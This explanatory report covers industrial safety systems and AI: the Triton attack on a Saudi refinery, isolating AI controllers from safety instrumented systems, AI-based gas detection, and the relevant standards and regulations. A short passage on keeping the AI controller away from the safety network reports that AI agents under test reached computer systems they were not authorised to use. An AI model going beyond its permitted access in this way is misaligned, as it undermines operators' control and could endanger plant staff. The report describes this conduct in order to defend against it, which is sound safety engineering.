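In 2017 attackers reached the safety system of a Saudi refinery with malware now known as Triton. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment against a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. The indictment alleges that he and others designed the malware to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. These are allegations, not court findings.

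The plant's staff did not immediately realise that this was an attack. E&E News, which names the plant as Petro Rabigh, reports that the manufacturer's specialists came in June 2017 to examine a safety unit that had tripped part of the complex. Two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline on 4 August, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) write in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* that only after repeated failures did the plant call in the security specialists who found the intruders. The paper also states that nobody had confidently identified the company.

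Jeffries and colleagues say the safety system stopped the process in August because an internal check of its own program failed, whereas news coverage described the shutdown as an attempt to prevent a gas release and explosion. If Jeffries and colleagues are right, the system's fail-safe design worked, and the process may never have been in danger. But this outcome also depended on the attackers making a mistake. If the attackers had succeeded, the refinery would have kept running with a safety system that appeared to work but might not have acted when needed.

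An attack like this can invalidate the usual PFD calculation, because the SIS no longer fails at a random moment. An attacker who controls both the control system and the SIS can create a demand and disable the response at the same time, as in the shared transmitter example.

Jeffries and colleagues found that the plant had not properly separated the safety system's network from its other networks. They recommend separating the safety system from the control system, and the control system from the office network. The safety system should accept changes to its program only while staff are making a legitimate change, and an alarm should sound whenever it enters programming mode. They also recommend keeping relief valves and other mechanical protections, which have no software to attack.

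### Keeping the AI controller away from the SIS

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents under test had reached computer systems they were not authorised to use. A company should therefore not rely on instructions to keep an agent out of the safety network. A reinforcement-learning policy that only calculates two valve positions cannot explore a network, but a language-model agent that can run programs might be able to. An attacker could also take over the computer running either kind of controller.

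Koelemij argues that AI systems should not be able to modify shutdown logic, change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass independent safeguards. The surest way to enforce this is to have no network route from the AI controller's computer to the equipment that programs the SIS. If the controller needs readings from the SIS, it can get them through hardware that sends data in only one direction. Changing a trip limit should require a person at the cabinet with a key. The company can then ask an outside team to try to reach the SIS from the AI controller's computer, and repeat the test whenever the network changes.

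This does not prevent every attack. An attacker who takes over the AI controller could still use its normal authority to move the plant gradually towards danger, through small changes that each look plausible. The separate trip still works if the danger appears as high pressure, but it may not help if the danger appears as unreacted feed at a normal temperature, however well the company protects its network.

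### What an operator can verify

A company can check part of each premise:

| Premise | What the company can check | What it still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Safety functions cover every hazard | Each listed hazard has a function, and a search has looked for dangerous states within the trip limits | The list is complete and the simulator includes the relevant physics |
| Demands stay rare | The number of demands before and after the AI controller took over | Future conditions will resemble past ones |
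| The SIS fails independently | Shared sensors, power supplies, networks and maintenance staff | The value of β, and that no shared cause remains undiscovered |
| The trip acts in time | The response time of each valve, and the time budget at the highest permitted production rate | The fastest possible deviation |
| Nobody disables the SIS | Bypass logs, the position of test levers, and whether the installed program matches the approved copy | Nobody has found a way around these checks |

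Independence and disabling can be checked mainly by inspection, and a company that finds a shared transmitter or an open bypass can usually fix it. Coverage is the weakest premise, because no test can show that a list of hazards is complete. It also gets weaker as the AI controller gains control of more valves.

A separate SIS can therefore make an unproven controller acceptable for hazards that a working trip detects in time, provided the number of demands stays low. If no trip detects a hazard in time, as with the build-up of unreacted feed, the company has to add a suitable safety function or narrow the controller's range until the hazard can't arise. If it can do neither, safety depends on the controller, and the company needs evidence that the controller is reliable enough.

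## Using AI inside the safety function, and what standards and regulators say

Fixed trip limits miss some hazards, such as unreacted feed that builds up at a normal temperature or a hot spot between two thermometers. A learned model that combines many readings or analyzes images might catch them. This is the best reason to put AI inside the safety function, but nobody can yet bound such a model's failures in the way the functional safety standards require.

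### Three ways to combine AI with a SIS

At Yokkaichi and Fadhili, a conventional safety instrumented system (SIS) protects a process controlled by AI. The AI model is not part of the safety function and affects it mainly by changing how often it has to act.

A model can also add diagnostics to an SIS. Suppose the model monitors the air pressure in a shutdown valve's actuator and warns when the stem begins to stick. With yearly proof tests, the single channel from the earlier examples has a PFD of 0.0044. If the model finds half of the hidden failures as soon as they occur, the PFD falls to 0.0022. If it finds none, the PFD stays at 0.0044.

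The company might instead rely on the program and test the valve every two years rather than every year. The PFD would then still be 0.0044 if the program works, but 0.0088 if it doesn't, and the company's records would not show the difference. An AI diagnosis therefore needs much more evidence behind it when it replaces a test than when it is used in addition to one.

In the most demanding arrangement, the model decides whether the plant trips.

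### A camera that trips the plant

Take an infrared camera that makes escaping gas visible around a compressor. A neural network decides once a second whether the picture shows a gas cloud. If it detects gas three times running, a relay cuts the power to the feed valve's solenoid. The company wants to claim SIL 2, so the PFD has to be below 0.01. (The case and its figures are assumed.)

| What the company claims | How far it can support the claim |
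|---|---|
| The camera, computer, relay and valve rarely break down | Well, from failure rates and proof tests |
| A dirty lens or frozen picture raises an alarm | Well, by creating these faults on purpose |
| The compiled code does the network's arithmetic correctly | Largely, by the usual software reviews |
| The network recognises gas leaks | Only for leaks like those in its tests |
| The network meets a complete specification | Not at all, because nobody can write down what every gas cloud looks like |

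If the hardware has a PFD of 0.0044, the network may miss at most 0.56% of leaks. About 540 test releases without a miss would support that figure with 95% confidence. Running that many is a lot of work but possible. Each release counts as one test, even if the company takes sixty pictures of it.

But suppose one leak in 20 at the plant happens in heavy rain, the tests included no rain, and the network misses every such leak. The true PFD is then about 0.054, which is only SIL 1, despite perfect test results. The yearly proof test, in which a technician releases bottled gas in front of the camera, would not reveal the problem either, because it shows only that the whole chain works for that gas cloud in that day's weather.

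The rules on systematic failures are a further obstacle because they assume that people first specify what software should do and then check that it does so. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, machine learning depends less on a specification and more on data. The camera could therefore fail to qualify for its SIL even if it passed every test.

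Conventional detectors have a similar weakness, because a fixed gas detector measures only the gas that reaches it. If the wind carries one leak in five past all the detectors, the safety function misses 20% of leaks, however reliable its electronics are. Engineers can at least calculate where gas will drift and mark the gaps on a drawing, but they have no equivalent map of the images a neural network misreads. Still, a company that rejects the camera because it is hard to put a limit on how many leaks it misses should also ask how many its present detectors miss.

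### Adding trips or blocking them

How the company connects the camera matters as much as how good the network is. Suppose the fixed detectors catch 80% of leaks. The camera catches 70% of the leaks that they miss and 90% of those that they catch. Leaving hardware faults aside, the results are:

| Arrangement | Leaks missed |
|---|---|
| Fixed detectors alone | 20% |
| Either the detectors or the camera can trip the plant | 6% |
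| The detectors and the camera must agree | 28% |

If the camera can only add trips, the company can leave it out of the SIL calculation. The fixed detectors keep their existing SIL, and the camera can catch leaks that they miss. If the camera can block a trip, it needs full proof, which is not yet possible. A company might be tempted to use it that way to get rid of false alarms, so the design review should check for this first.

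The add-only arrangement also has a drawback, because it can cause needless trips. The network makes about 31 million decisions a year, and glare or steam that causes one wrong decision may easily cause three in a row. Each needless trip requires a restart, which has its own dangers. If false trips are common, the camera should raise an alarm instead of triggering a trip.

German accident insurers favour a similar compromise for machines. In *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, published in the insurers' journal, Beckers (2025) says that classical methods cannot rigorously prove an AI system safe, because a tiny change in conditions can sometimes alter a model's decision and nobody can test every situation. He recommends using AI for assistance functions, which supplement existing safety functions but do not formally count towards the required risk reduction, and which must not create new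 hazards. He expects a full proof to become more likely as research and standards advance.

### What TR 5469 proposes

TR 5469, published in January 2024, is informative, which means it sets no requirements for companies to meet. TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

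Its classification scheme, which it offers as an example, starts with how a company uses the AI:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | The gas camera trips the compressor |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no automatic decisions | A program warns that a valve is sticking |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model writes trip logic |
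| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model writes a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An AI controller changes the number of demands |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An isolated program schedules deliveries |

Level B carries risks that are easy to overlook. Trip logic written by a chatbot is ordinary software that engineers can read, but Beckers points out that many software checks also examine the development process, and that the standards call for qualified tools. A chatbot does not easily meet that requirement.

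The other half of the scheme sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs extra methods beyond those standards, and such methods exist. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. One product can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

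The scheme has no adequate set of methods for Class III technology at any level from A1 to C. TR 5469's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. A Class III controller that does this therefore has no accepted route under the scheme, even with a separate SIS. A company could try to show that its controller belongs at level D, but a controller that moves the protected plant's valves will nearly always affect the demand rate. Levels A to C also allow training only during development, so a controller that kept learning in service would not fit them.

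Elsewhere the text is less strict and allows statistical evidence to count towards justifying Class II and even Class III technology. Such evidence gives only a confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard upper limit, and that interval is valid if the test data resemble the data in service. The text also suggests adding examples of rare but severe events to the data. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but the company must then reweight the results before using them to calculate a PFD.

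### Its three architectures, and the Norwegian extension

TR 5469 describes three ways to build a system around a learned component:

- A back-up without AI takes over when a monitor detects trouble, as in the Simplex architecture.
- A supervisor keeps the component's output within safe limits, as a safety filter does.
- Several learned components vote or have their outputs combined.

These suit a controller better than a trip function. A controller's back-up can keep the plant running, but the simplest back-up for a gas camera whose readings are in doubt is to trip the plant. Falling back on the fixed detectors would be better. Limits are also of little use when the only possible outputs are "trip" and "don't trip", except for the rule that the camera may never block a trip.

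Voting helps only if the networks make different mistakes. Shared misses limit the benefit, just as common-cause failures do for redundant transmitters. TR 5469 therefore recommends using different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware for each network.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presented a draft that reserved voting for cases with no suitable back-up and no known limits. In the published text, any one of the three architectures can be sufficient. We prefer the draft's order for a hazardous plant, because it is much easier to prove that a conventional back-up works than to prove that two networks are independent.

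Myklebust and colleagues extend the TR 5469 architecture, in which one supervisory component watches the AI and switches to the back-up. They split this task between the monitoring component and the human supervisor described earlier. They also add steps to the life cycle of a SIS: a hazard analysis of the AI itself, data preparation, training, validation and a decision on when to retrain. They say that existing functional safety standards do not cover these steps, and they expect AI to be used inside a safety function only in rare cases.

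The human supervisor can judge over days or weeks whether the model is still fit for use. A person would usually be too slow for a single trip, so the back-up has to switch in automatically.

*No safe AI standardization in sight at present* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2025), written for a reliability conference in Turin, examines TR 5469. The contents of TR 5469 lend some support to the paper's title. For Class II technology, the classification table specifies only an "appropriate set of requirements", which the user has to assemble from existing standards and a review of the literature, so two competent companies could assemble very different sets for the same gas camera.

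### Standards in preparation

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. It is a technical specification, which can contain requirements, unlike a technical report. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use with the applicable functional safety standards. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains application examples. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, it was still a committee draft, which can change considerably, when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

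The proposal covers the same three uses as TR 5469: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI as a development tool. According to BSI, it also includes general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will not fill the gap soon. Voting on Parts 1 and 2 closes on 13 November 2026. IEC's entry for Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), lists a clarification on AI among the changes and describes AI as a class of software technology. But the accompanying new requirements concern human factors and security in the hazard and risk analysis. For the rest, Part 1 refers to external guidance. The software requirements belong in Part 3.

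A company that wants to certify the gas camera in 2026 has an informative report, an unfinished specification and a general standard that refers to other documents for guidance. It can still make a case to an assessor, but it has to justify its methods as well as its results.

### What regulators require and recommend

Havtil, Norway's offshore regulator, takes the firmest position. It told companies in a letter that its existing regulations apply to AI as they do to any other technology. If AI forms part of a barrier function, it must meet the same requirements for reliability, integrity, robustness and independence. Where the rules require fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown or process safety systems to be independent, they must remain so when AI is added. Test criteria must cover faults and accidents as well as normal operation, and companies must document the training data and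 make the documentation available for audits.

The letter explains existing legal duties and does not ban AI. In practice, though, the gas camera can't yet meet the letter's standard as the only shutdown trigger. Havtil says AI technology is in many cases not documented and reliable enough, and that the precautionary principle should apply while knowledge is weak.

Britain's HSE is still collecting evidence for its approach. Chambers and colleagues gathered 247 uses of AI. Control of plant or equipment made up 21% of them, mostly in construction, transport and manufacturing, and writing health and safety documents made up about 25%. Respondents said they used parallel safety systems without AI, automatic shutdown or fallback, and standards such as TR 5469. The study describes industry practice and doesn't set requirements.

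A smaller finding from the survey is relevant to gas and flame detection. For computer vision, 23.5% of responses gave the type of AI technology as "don't know". The researchers suggest that many users buy complete camera systems without realising that they contain a neural network. A plant could therefore have AI in a safety function without having chosen to use it. Purchasing staff should ask the supplier whether a system contains AI, and ask again after each software update.

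The German nuclear safety body GRS examined the use and qualification of AI in nuclear facilities for the federal office for nuclear waste safety. Its report, *Einsatz und Qualifizierung von Methoden der künstlichen Intelligenz in kerntechnischen Anlagen* (Gebhardt, Mbonjo and Shvab, 2024), found AI already in practical use for diagnosis and prediction, such as detecting wear in pipes. Learned control of reactors was still at the research stage. Real accident data are scarce, so developers train on simulations, and it is often impossible to test every operating state.

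GRS also reviewed ways to qualify such systems. One, AMLAS, divides the safety case for a learned component into six phases, from defining its scope to monitoring it in service. It states what each phase should achieve but prescribes no test method or metric, so it does not define how much evidence is enough. The study gives its authors' opinion and is not binding on the federal office or plant operators.

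In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance for the owners of systems that run physical equipment. It advises them to understand how AI can fail, consider whether a task needs AI, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. The guidance is not legally binding.

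### The EU AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

A safety component can become high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first is through product law. Beckers explains that, for machinery, an AI system is automatically high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under the machinery rules and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

The second is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. One entry, which Myklebust and colleagues reproduce, covers safety components that help to run essential services, including gas, water, heat and power supplies, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. A gas camera that trips a compressor on the public gas network would probably fall under this entry. The same camera at a chemical works would not, although a leak there could be just as dangerous, so it would be high-risk only if product law made it so.

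The Act may also apply to an AI controller outside the SIS. Its 2024 text defines "safety component" to include a component whose failure endangers people or property, even if that component performs no safety function. A company therefore can't assume that a controller is exempt because a separate system trips the plant.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for products. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

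The Machinery Regulation applies earlier, from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the old Machinery Directive. It covers machines such as compressors, not the chemical process as a whole. Its list of safety components includes those with fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning. The wording leaves unclear whether this includes a network that engineers train once and then freeze, as most safety engineers would insist on doing.

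According to Beckers, the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific requirements and relies on its link to the AI Act for them. He wrote before the 2026 amendment, so manufacturers should check the amended text for how the two laws now interact. A compressor maker that sells a learned trip function in 2027 may have to meet the machinery rules more than a year before the AI Act's duties for products begin.
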